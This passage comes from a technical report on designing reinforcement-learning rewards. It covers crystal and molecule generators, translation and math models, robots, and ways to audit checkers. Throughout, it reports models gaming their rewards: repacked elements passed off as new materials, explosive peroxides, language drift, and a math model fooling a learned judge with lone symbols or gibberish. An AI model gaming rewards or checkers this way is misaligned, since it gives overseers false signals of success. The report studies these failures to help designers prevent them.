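| Penalty for every poorly referenced hull | 841 (33.6%) | 3.6% | 811 |
| Final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 23.5% | 871 |
| Chemeleon2 as released | 915 (36.6%) | 7.9% | 843 |
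| Chemeleon2 with the final reward | 1,093 (43.7%) | 2.1% | 1,070 |

The gain from 13.4% to 45.5% remains large when the doubtful cases are left out. Only four of the 1,138 are single elements. The unguarded run does nearly as well in the first column, but in the last column it is only 31% better than the original model.

The two controls are less convincing than they look. For best-of-N, the team generated 47,795 structures from the original model, about as many as training used, and kept the 2,500 with the best scores for stability alone. Most of these were known compounds, and only 11.5% of the valid ones were novel. But at the original model's rate of 13.4%, the pool should have contained about 6,400 apparent discoveries before removing duplicates, so a ranking that also checked novelty could have done far better. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because the trained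 generator doesn't need this search each time someone uses it.

In the other control, reinforcement learning could change the atoms' positions and the cell but not the elements. The score fell to 9.8%, below where it started. The team takes this as a sign that most of the gain comes from choosing elements, which is plausible. But the run may simply have been set up badly, because its share of metastable structures fell from 27.2% to 18.7% even though it was rewarded only for stability.

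The reward and the benchmark also overlap. Both test uniqueness and novelty, use the UMA potential, and build their hulls from the same reference data. But the benchmark's novelty test is harder because it uses millions of structures that the reward doesn't. Without the uniqueness and novelty term, training still reached 39.3% and kept about 80% of the full gain.

The team checked the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that no reward had used. On hulls with at least 12 reference phases, DFT and UMA gave the same metastability result for 63 of 67 structures, and their energies differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average. This is good evidence that training didn't succeed mainly by exploiting errors in UMA.

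But most of those 67 structures came from earlier runs. For the final model, UMA and DFT agree on 20 of 22, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 29%. One of those 20 agreements was rather lucky, because UMA put a cobalt–holmium compound at 0.101 eV per atom, just over the limit, while DFT put it at 0.283.

But only 69.8% of the final model's structures pass the benchmark's basic validity checks, down from 94.1%. The reward's own sanity checks evidently let through many structures that the benchmark rejects. The mSUN score already counts these failures against the model, so they don't inflate it.

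The final model is also no better than the original at finding new crystals that are fully stable rather than metastable. It found 7, compared with 8 for the original model and 72 for best-of-N. The reward gives the model little incentive to go beyond metastability, because moving from 0.07 eV per atom above the hull to the hull itself adds only 0.07, while the composition bonus can add 0.4.

The compositions of the new compounds raise a further doubt. Training raised the average formation energy from −0.733 to −0.055 eV per atom, so a typical crystal is now barely lower in energy than its separate elements. Of the final model's 22 structures in the DFT comparison, 19 contain only metals. They include HgK₁₉, which has one mercury atom for every 19 potassium atoms, and Nd₈TmY, a mixture of three similar metals.

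A single mercury atom is enough to avoid the penalty for pure elements. Similar metals such as neodymium, thulium and yttrium can also share a crystal with little change in energy, so many arrangements of them will lie near the hull. In real alloys such atoms usually mix at random, so it is doubtful that each ordered arrangement is a separate discovery. This looks like a milder form of the exploit that the last guard was supposed to prevent. The sample is too small to show how common it is, but a designer could count how many apparent discoveries differ from a known metal by only a few atoms.

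### The same reward in another generator

Prakash and colleagues also exchanged rewards with Chemeleon2. They trained OMatG on Park and Walsh's reward and Chemeleon2 on their own:

| Reward | In OMatG | In Chemeleon2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward from Prakash and colleagues | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Chemeleon2's own reward | 18.6% | 36.6% |

The new reward gives a higher score in both generators, so its benefit isn't limited to the one the team developed it in. But the comparison shows that a loophole can be easy to exploit in one generator and almost impossible to exploit in another.

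Chemeleon2's reward doesn't penalise pure elements. They make up only 1.0% of the apparent discoveries from its own generator, but with the same reward in OMatG they made up 4.1% or 7.5%, depending on whether the structures were relaxed before scoring. The difference probably comes from how Chemeleon2 produces crystals. Reinforcement learning changes only an internal code, a list of numbers that a separate network called a decoder turns into atoms. The decoder was trained on a database of known materials and stays fixed, so it seldom produces a pure element whatever code it receives. OMatG chooses each element directly and has no such restriction.

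The fixed decoder therefore acts as a constraint that isn't written into the reward. A designer who copies a published reward into a more flexible generator doesn't get this protection. The protection is also imperfect, since 87 of 10,000 structures in one released Chemeleon2 set were single-element discoveries, including 28 copies of one packing of potassium.

With the new reward, Chemeleon2 arguably gives the best result in the study. It has 1,070 apparent discoveries on well-referenced hulls, compared with 871 for OMatG, and 52 of its new crystals are fully stable, compared with 7 of OMatG's. Its average formation energy is −0.837 eV per atom, so it can't be relying on weakly bound mixtures of metals as much as OMatG does. The same reward formula led Chemeleon2 towards strongly bound compounds and OMatG towards alloys.

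These figures come from single runs, and they depend heavily on the setup. When the team relaxed structures before scoring them in Chemeleon2, the new reward's result fell from 43.7% to 23.5%. In OMatG, relaxing first slightly raised the result for Chemeleon2's reward, from 16.0% to 18.6%. To judge a reward's safety, a designer needs to know its formula, which generator produces the structures, and what happens to them before scoring.

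### Greasy molecules and explosive oxygen

Drug designers met the same problem earlier. A docking program estimates how tightly a molecule would fit into a pocket on a protein, and it tends to give good scores to large, greasy molecules. These stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so they usually make bad drugs. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a generator on the docking score alone to show how easy the score is to exploit. With 10,000 evaluations, the generator matched the best scores other methods had reached with up to 400,000, and its top-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy.

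The next reward multiplied the docking score by the result from a program that searches for a way to synthesise the molecule. In one setup, the program found a route for 84% of the molecules with good docking scores, but these still averaged only 0.36 on a drug-likeness scale from 0 to 1. Adding drug-likeness and structural simplicity to the reward raised drug-likeness to 0.70 and lowered the average molecular weight from 442 to 368, but it also reduced the number of distinct good molecules found in 1,000 evaluations from 49 to 4.

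Each extra requirement mainly improved the property it measured, so the designer had to know which properties to list. Guo and Schwaller advise including every property that will matter later, which is sensible but turns the final tests into training rewards. The program used to judge whether the molecules could be made was also used to train the generator, and Guo and Schwaller stress that passing its check doesn't guarantee that a molecule can be made.

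Molecules can become greasier even when the reward includes no docking score. In *Atomic Design Transformer*, Kotani (2026) trained a generator with a reward based on xTB, a fast approximate quantum-mechanical method. A molecule passes if its bonds stay the same when xTB relaxes its structure. Training raised the pass rate from about 55% to 98%, and extra reward terms kept the molecules' size and mix of elements close to those of a reference database.

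However, nothing controlled how well the molecules dissolve. Chemists measure greasiness by log P, the base-10 logarithm of how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. For molecules built around a benzene ring, average log P rose from 2.99 to 4.14, roughly a 14-fold stronger preference for oil. Their average weight fell slightly, so size doesn't explain the change. Kotani also estimates that about 3% of the molecules pass despite being chemically doubtful, so the 98% is best read as agreement with xTB. Some of these doubtful molecules, for example, have opposite charges on neighbouring atoms in unlikely places.

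*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a language model trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. Some require a molecule with a given number of atoms of each element, and others require a change that makes a molecule more soluble. The model exploited early versions of the checker. It used up leftover oxygen atoms by joining them in pairs, which makes a peroxide. Peroxides are often unstable, and some are explosive. To raise solubility, it added hydrazine groups, pairs of joined nitrogen atoms that are often toxic.

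Hand-written rules, learned models and drug-likeness scores all failed to stop this. The team then built a library of the ring systems and small groups of atoms found in molecules that chemists have made. The checker rejects any answer that contains a ring or group missing from the library. The team found this check essential, and it caused many rejections in some tasks.

The model then used too many nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. These are common in real chemistry, so they pass the library check, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. For the last 50 of the final phase's 434 training steps, the team gave a bonus to correct answers without nitro groups or several other unwanted features, including peroxides and hydrazines. Because only correct answers could earn it, the bonus worked like the gated rewards for short mathematics answers. Adding it so late also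 left the model little time to learn to exploit it.

A similar thing happened in the model's written reasoning, which the reward didn't assess. Arabic characters began to appear, so the team used another language model to remove examples containing them from the data for the next stage. In that stage, the model began to use Cyrillic characters, and the team added a filter for more than two dozen writing systems and character sets. Foreign characters earned no reward, so this was drift rather than reward hacking, but it shows how removing a symptom can leave its cause in place.

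### Does patching converge?

By some measures, the crystal patches did converge. In three runs with the single-element guard, made before the novelty term was added, Prakash and colleagues found only 2 to 15 repacked elements per 1,000 structures. They had also decided in advance to investigate any family of poorly referenced compounds with more than 15 discoveries in the final model's 1,000-structure test. The largest family, compounds of bromine and caesium, had 11. A threshold like this is easy to set and makes a new exploit harder to explain away afterwards, but it can only detect what it counts, so it would not detect an increase in well-referenced alloys.

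The result also holds only for a particular generator and amount of training. In the unguarded runs, comparing 32 structures at a time instead of 16 raised the number of repacked elements from 253 to 307 per 1,000, with the same total number of training samples. A reward that seems safe after 750 rounds may not be safe after 7,500. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that blaming badly specified rewards leads to little advice beyond improving them, and that designers also need to study how hacks emerge during training.

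Some patches are much more durable than others. Capping the stability reward at zero removed the benefit of every error that placed a crystal far below the hull, in any chemical system, including ones the team had never seen. The penalty for single elements blocks only pure elements, so it misses nearly pure compounds such as HgK₁₉. It therefore helps to identify the incentive that produced an exploit before banning the particular output.

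The ether0 library is broader than a ban because it rejects everything unfamiliar by default, so the model can't get credit for a molecule with a new ring system. That may be acceptable for a model that answers chemistry questions, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a generator meant to discover new materials.

Designers can find some loopholes earlier by auditing a checker before training, but they also need a final check that played no part in the reward. The DFT calculations served as that check for the potential's errors, but they would not have exposed the single-element exploit. The team ran DFT on seven repacked elements, and six came out as metastable. For a 12-atom packing of copper, DFT gave an energy only 0.003 eV per atom above the hull. The energies were right, and the mistake was to count such structures as new materials. Sorting the apparent discoveries by number of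 elements revealed the mistake without any quantum-mechanical calculation.

DFT also can't settle the poorly referenced cases. Its results matched UMA's on 19 of 21 of them, but its hull came from the same database and lacked the same competing phases. In the A₃B example, even a perfect calculation of that crystal's energy would not show that AB was missing from the hull. Someone would have to calculate the energies of possible competitors, or try to make the crystal in a laboratory and see what forms.

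## How are reward weights chosen, and when are hard constraints better?

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward this way.

### Tuning by hand

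Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose the reward, the training algorithm and its settings.

Even in this simple world, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. They tended to score each situation by how good it was, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert ranks the situations sensibly, giving 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. If the food is six steps from the water, an agent that uses both eats for about 10 steps, spends about 7 steps hungry and thirsty while it walks to the water and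 drinks, and takes 6 more to walk back, hungry but not thirsty. It earns 10 − 7 + 3 = 6 in 23 steps, or 0.26 per step. An agent that never eats and keeps drinking at the water earns more, at least 0.35 per step.

Of the experts, 68% also fitted their rewards so closely to their training setups that the rewards worked worse with a different algorithm or different settings. In a separate experiment, the team compared 5,196 rewards for this world and found that a reward's rank under one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm was a poor predictor of its rank under another. Copying weights from a published system is therefore risky, as the exchange of rewards between two crystal generators also showed.

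Driving research had similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 papers. In 13 of them, the reward depended on how the car drove, such as whether it stayed near the centre of the lane or avoided changing lanes, as well as on the outcome. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from doing so even to move away from a pedestrian.

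One of the checks is to calculate how much crash risk a reward allows. Suppose finishing a trip scores 10, crashing scores −100 and staying parked scores 0. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11, a rate no passenger would accept. Raising the crash penalty to a million lowers that threshold to about one trip in 100,000. But a car that is still learning crashes far more often than that, so its best policy for now is to stay parked.

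These studies are a few years old, and language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy and revises the code based on the results. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing returns. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped. Automation has made trial and error faster, but the designer still needs a trustworthy measure of success to compare the trials.

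### Why equal weights rarely have equal effects

GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a reward's effect on training depends on how much it varies within that group as well as on its weight. Suppose two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so the first accounts for 0.25/0.2525, or 99%, of the variance of the total.

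*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for large groups. When the rewards are independent, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.10, so the second reward would need ten times the weight to have the same influence as the first.

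These proportions change during training even when the weights are fixed. A pass-or-fail check has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the outputs pass and 0.05 when 399 in 400 pass. Physical checks also use different units, and measuring a residual in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its standard deviation by 1,000.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate. One reward scored accuracy and the other scored readability. The readability score varied more, and it didn't check the language of the text. A Llama model trained to translate English into readable Chinese often produced text that wasn't Chinese.

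### Normalising each reward separately

Their remedy is to put each reward on a common scale before adding them up:

A = (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + (r₂ − mean₂)/sd₂ + …

Each mean and standard deviation comes from the group of outputs for the same prompt. If the K rewards are independent, each reward then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), whatever units the designer uses.

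For the table, a language model judged each translation against the starting model's translation. The last two rows show results with a large penalty added for text in the wrong language.

| Training | Output not in Chinese | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO on the sum | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Each reward normalised | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
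| Each reward normalised, with penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Normalisation reduced the influence of a faulty reward, but repairing the fault worked about as well. In another experiment, a reward for general quality conflicted with one for answer length, and normalisation barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues call this the right outcome for conflicting goals. It could equally mean that the two rewards cancelled out and the model learned very little.

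GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the same normalisation with a weight on each term, then normalises the totals again across the whole batch. It also preserves differences that GRPO loses. If one of two outputs earns no reward and the other earns one reward of 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second output earns both rewards. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (These figures again divide by one fewer than the number of outputs.)

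In five training runs on a task where a small model had to call software tools, GDPO modestly improved on GRPO, raising average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO reduced correct formatting to zero.

Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't make a hard reward easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve math problems in under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition test, reducing the weight on length to three-quarters or half of its original value changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only reducing it to a quarter had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. It raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

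The case for normalising rewards separately is stronger in engineering design, where many candidates can't be simulated at all. Suppose four of eight circuits are invalid and score −1, while the four valid ones score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. Normalising all eight together gives the worst valid circuit an advantage of 0.97 and the best 1.03, so training hardly distinguishes them. *SLIC* (2026), a method for optimising analog circuits, compares validity across the whole group and performance only among the circuits with usable measurements. In this example, the performance advantages would then run from −1.34 to +1.34.

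### When normalising magnifies trivial differences

As with the gated length rewards described earlier, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. When a check is nearly satisfied, this can cancel out the task reward. Suppose one robot trial completes the task with a slip score of 0.990, and another fails with a slip score of 0.992. The plain sums are 1.990 and 0.992, so training favours the success. Normalising each reward separately gives the success +1 for the task and −1 for slip, and the failure −1 and +1. Both totals are zero, so the success contributes nothing to the update.

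A gap of 0.002 may also be measurement error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise that GRPO's division adds to an update. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so reducing their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise it 100-fold if everything else stayed the same.

*What Broke & Why* reports four unsuccessful runs with variants of GDPO and concludes that normalising auxiliary rewards alongside correctness weakens the correctness signal. The runs are weak evidence for this because one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

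Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep the normalisation but reduce the weight of any reward that is close to its maximum:

new weight = old weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here, s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and the exponent γ (not the discount factor) controls how strongly the weights are adjusted. With γ = 0.75, a length reward at 95% of its range keeps 11% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 68%.

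The table shows average results on four mathematics tests for a model trained to give correct and short answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO on the sum | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| GDPO with reduced weights for nearly satisfied rewards | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO does much better than the plain sum here but still loses accuracy compared with the starting model. The adjusted version keeps the accuracy and saves more than half the tokens. In other experiments, the adjusted version was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO in 10.

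The formula assumes that the remaining range is attainable, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. With physics rewards, noise in an optical-flow model can keep a residual above zero even for perfect clips. The reward would then always appear to have room for improvement and would keep too much of its weight.

A designer can avoid much of this by measuring each reward's standard deviation once, before training, and dividing the reward by that fixed number. Ichihara and colleagues found that this did nearly as well as normalising within each group and prevented the hacking. With a fixed divisor, a satisfied check loses influence as its scores become more alike. However, the divisor can be wrong for new data, so the designer needs to reassess it when the prompts change.

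### Products and geometric means

A product or geometric mean makes it harder for a high score on one property to make up for a low score on another. *MOLRGEN* (Formont, Darrin et al., 2026) trains language models to design molecules for up to three properties at once, such as docking score and drug-likeness, each scaled from 0 to 1. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores, which is (r₁ × r₂ × r₃)^(1/3) for three properties, so a molecule can't earn a high reward by satisfying only some of them.

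| Molecule's scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the balanced molecule last, and the geometric mean ranks it first. A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so raising a score from 0.1 to 0.11 helps as much as raising another from 0.9 to 0.99. This gives the agent a strong incentive to improve whichever property is worst.

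When rewards are multiplied, a single zero removes all credit. If three pass-or-fail requirements are independent and 10% of outputs meet each one, only one output in 1,000 meets all three, so a group of 16 contains a nonzero product less than 2% of the time. If the rewards are added instead, over 99% of groups contain some reward. Multiplying suits a generator that already meets most of the requirements some of the time.

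With physical residuals, a product can turn out to be a sum in disguise. A common way to convert a residual e into a score between 0 and 1 is exp(−e). Multiplying two such scores gives

exp(−e₁) × exp(−e₂) = exp(−(e₁ + e₂))

This ranks outputs in the same order as the sum of the residuals, so a low residual on one law can still compensate for a high one on another. To prevent that, the score must fall to zero once a residual reaches an unacceptable level.

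### Setting a limit instead of a price

A weight sets how much reward the agent loses for breaking a rule, but the designer often knows only the acceptable limit. For instance, a motor may have a rated torque, but nothing about the motor determines how much walking speed should offset one newton-metre of torque.

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the limit directly. It looks for a policy π that solves

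maximise J_task(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where J_cost is the average of whatever the designer wants to limit and d is the limit. A common method trains on J_task − λJ_cost, in which the multiplier λ is a weight that the algorithm sets. After each round, it updates the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_cost − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit, and it falls, possibly to zero, while the policy stays below the limit. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

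Suppose a robot's motors may exceed their rated torque in at most 1% of steps. A fast gait earns a task reward of 1.00 and exceeds the rated torque in 5% of steps. A careful gait earns 0.90 and exceeds it in 1%. The multiplier starts at 2 and η is 20.

| Multiplier | Fast gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 − 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.900 | 0.90 − 2.0 × 0.01 = 0.880 |
| 2.8 | 1.00 − 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.860 | 0.90 − 2.8 × 0.01 = 0.872 |

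At first the fast gait scores higher. It exceeds the limit by 0.04, so the multiplier λ rises from 2 to 2 + 20 × 0.04 = 2.8. The careful gait then scores higher, and because it exactly meets the limit, λ stops changing. If the designer had doubled all the task rewards, λ would have kept rising until it offset the change, whereas someone would have had to retune a fixed weight.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used constraints to train several legged robots with different bodies to cross difficult ground, in simulation and in reality. They tuned only one reward coefficient, while the four-legged robot at the start of this report has a 19-term reward. Each constraint still needs a limit, but an engineer can look up a motor's torque limit in its data sheet. The study is good evidence that constraints reduce tuning, but it doesn't show that they prevent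 reward hacking.

The multiplier reacts only after a violation, so it tends to overshoot and swing back. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, note that a policy can take unsafe actions during these swings, a serious problem when training on real hardware. Their method for groups of drones and vehicles instead requires each update to shrink any existing violation by a set fraction. In their tests, it produced 76.3% fewer violations during training than an earlier constrained method and 95.5% fewer than a method without constraints. The system also changes how agents choose between discrete actions and how they estimate future reward, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new constraint.

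A limit on the average can also allow dangerous extremes. A motor that applies 5 newton-metres for 99 steps and 505 for one step averages 10. If 20 newton-metres would damage the motor, the designer should limit how often torque exceeds 20, or have the controller cut off any command above it. The cut-off is the hardest kind of constraint, because the agent cannot break it whatever the reward.

### Robots that stand still

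Penalties can make standing still the better policy early in training, before the robot has found a good gait, as happened with the energy-based reward described earlier. If one joint-limit violation cancels the reward for 20 steps of perfect walking, a robot early in training that hits its limits more than once every 20 steps can also do better by standing still.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a related failure in the hand-written walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote one policy that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The raters were two of the study's authors, but their judgment isn't needed to see that a walking reward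 is faulty if a robot can earn it by rocking in place.

A constraint reduces the incentive to stand still because its multiplier falls when violations are below the limit, which a fixed penalty can't do. In the torque example, a motionless robot's violations would be 1 percentage point below the limit, so the multiplier would fall by 0.2 per round until walking again scored higher than standing still. But the constraint can't help if the robot can collect the task reward by rocking in place. It also can't supply a gait that stays within the limit. If every gait available to the robot exceeds the rated torque in 3% of steps, the robot can meet the 1% limit by walking a third of the time.

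Another way to enforce a limit is early termination, which ends the trial as soon as the agent breaks the limit. The agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. At 5 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points. The loss grows automatically with performance, because a robot that walks well has more reward to lose. However, if penalties make the average step worth less than zero, the robot does best by falling over immediately to end the trial. A designer who uses early termination therefore has to keep the reward for an ordinary step positive.

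### Dirt under the rug

The small simulation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows both the appeal of a constraint and its main weakness. A 5-by-5 grid contains four patches of dirt and a bin, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, which is the true objective, or cover it with a rug, which satisfies the sensor just as well.

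An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two patches and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty of 1, with a fixed multiplier of 2, for each patch the agent covers and for any dirt it still holds at the end. The agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two patches.

In this world, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's hands, so

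gain in sensor score = dirt delivered + cost

If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below K, the dirt delivered is at least the gain in sensor score minus K. With K = 0, the sensor score measures cleaning exactly. This guarantee is much stronger than any choice of weight could give.

The experiment doesn't test the hard cap, though, because its fixed multiplier is an ordinary penalty. The new agent also drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first agent didn't have. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the amount of dirt delivered fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty probably made hiding dirt unattractive, while the demonstrations taught the agent to deliver it. The figures are also inconsistent, because both agents start from the same layout and finish with a sensor score of 23, but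 their reported gains are 2 and 3.

The guarantee holds only because Osei built the world and could list every way to deceive the sensor. If the agent could also push dirt behind a wall, the sensor score would rise without penalty and the equation would no longer hold. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the cap.

A limit on a badly measured quantity has the same weakness as a reward for it. A motionless clip meets any limit on the constant-acceleration residual. In the crystal study, a rule that accepted anything within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull would still have admitted many oxygen–fluorine compounds, because missing reference phases made them look stable. If the limit is set just above the measurement noise, a motionless clip and a good moving one both pass, and the choice between them depends on the task reward. Giving full marks to any residual within the noise has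 the same effect. So constraints work best when the quantity is easy to measure, the limit has a physical meaning, and the task reward clearly favours doing something over doing nothing.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Sometimes a designer adds a reward only to speed up learning and doesn't want it to change the goal. Potential-based shaping does this. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that says how promising each state s is, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

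F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is again the discount factor. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of φ.

If φ is minus the distance to a bin and γ is 1, moving from 4 cells away to 3 earns −3 − (−4) = +1, and moving back earns −1. A bonus of 1 for each step towards the bin, with no deduction for steps away, would reward an agent for walking back and forth forever.

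Over a whole trial, the shaping rewards cancel except at the ends:

total = γ^T φ(final state) − φ(starting state)

where T is the number of steps. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only the starting state matters, and no policy can change that. Osei used this kind of shaping to guide the cleaning agent towards dirt and then the bin. A bonus for every second a car spends near the centre of its lane doesn't have this form, because the car can keep collecting it.

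The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't replace a slip penalty. To matter, the penalty must make a sliding gait worse than a steady one, and shaping can't change which gait is best. For a video generator that produces a finished clip in a single action, the shaping reward is the same for every clip and has no effect. Shaping could help a crystal generator that works in 63 steps by indicating which unfinished crystals look promising.

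GRPO can break the protection that the 1999 theorem gives. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents whose extra reward was λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), where λ was an ordinary weight and Φ measured how well the agent had predicted its next observation. These rewards nearly cancel over a trial, so a small λ should have made them harmless. But GRPO divided each step's reward by the spread of the single-step rewards, not by the spread of the trial totals. When the task reward is the same at every step, λ therefore cancels out, as the brevity weight did in groups of wrong answers. The resulting advantages reached 5 to 9 standard deviations, and training collapsed. A designer who relies on the theorem has to check how the update changes the added rewards.

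### Building the law in

The most dependable way to enforce a law is to make violations impossible. The stretched string from the Poisson example must have zero displacement at x = 0 and x = 1. If a network produces N(x) and the program outputs

u(x) = x(1 − x)N(x)

then both ends are at zero whatever the network does. The boundary needs no reward, weight or checker. A robot simulator provides similar protection, since the policy chooses torques and the simulator calculates the motion. The policy can't break Newton's laws by wishing for a different acceleration, but it can exploit errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

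Known physics can also help the agent estimate the value of its actions. In *TRIDENT*, a fixed formula supplies part of the estimate of future reward, and a network learns the rest. This doesn't change the reward, so the best policy stays the same. Meng and colleagues had first tried combining existing methods with a physics term in the reward, but the result was unstable and often worse than the methods alone.

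Some methods that claim to build physics in still use a penalty. Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, start from the equation of motion for a robot arm,

M × acceleration + b = torque

where M describes how the arm's mass is distributed and b covers gravity and other forces. A network predicts the acceleration, and training penalises the policy by a weight times the square of the equation's residual. The team reports large gains, including up to 79.5% better final precision and a success rate more than 7% higher in a task where the arm slides an object.

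However, the simulator's real acceleration satisfies this equation for any torque. If M and b are exact, the residual is M times the network's prediction error, so the penalty steers the arm towards movements the network predicts well. Chandra and colleagues say their formula avoids this problem, but judging by the algebra, it does not appear to. Predictable movements may well be smoother and more precise, so the gains can be real even if the policy obeys Newton's laws no better than before.

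Building a law into a generator makes its errors harder to correct when the law doesn't apply. A generator that had to give every object constant acceleration could never show a ball bouncing, even if its training data included many real bounces.

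## How can a checker be tested before training?

A checker will score any output, including one a designer makes by hand to fool it, so the designer can look for loopholes before training starts. Where to look depends on the kind of checker.

### What each kind of checker leaves out

Some checkers only pass or fail an output. They give every passing output the same score, so they stop guiding training once nearly all outputs pass, which is called saturation. A graded score still distinguishes between passing outputs, but some of the differences it rewards may be measurement noise.

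A checker can also look at either the outcome or the process. If it checks only the final number in a physics answer, a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out will earn full reward. A process check looks at the steps or reasons. If it tests whether they are valid but not whether they are relevant, a model can earn more reward by adding valid but irrelevant ones.

The last choice is between an exact program and a learned judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. The team then fine-tuned a small judge to reconsider the rejected answers, which raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%.

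Training with the better judge gave worse results. After about 450 rounds, the reward jumped while a reference score from GPT-4o fell. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

A simple test exposes this weakness without any training. The team gave several judges 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the answers that were lone symbols and 35.0% of those that opened with a phrase such as a claim to be correct. A different judge, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2% of each kind, and a model trained against it didn't learn to hack it. The small judge also did badly on this test before it was fine-tuned, but the model trained against that version never exploited the weakness. So a bad result shows that a loophole exists, but the agent may not find it.

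Many physical checkers have both kinds of weakness, because they are programs that rely on a learned model such as an optical-flow network.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Measuring a checker's faults requires a true score, which physical designs usually lack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task outside physics, where a computer can calculate the true score exactly. The task involves an access policy, which is a list of rules that allows or blocks a request to a computer system based on ten facts, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. The facts can combine in 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all and find every smallest set of facts that guarantees a given decision.

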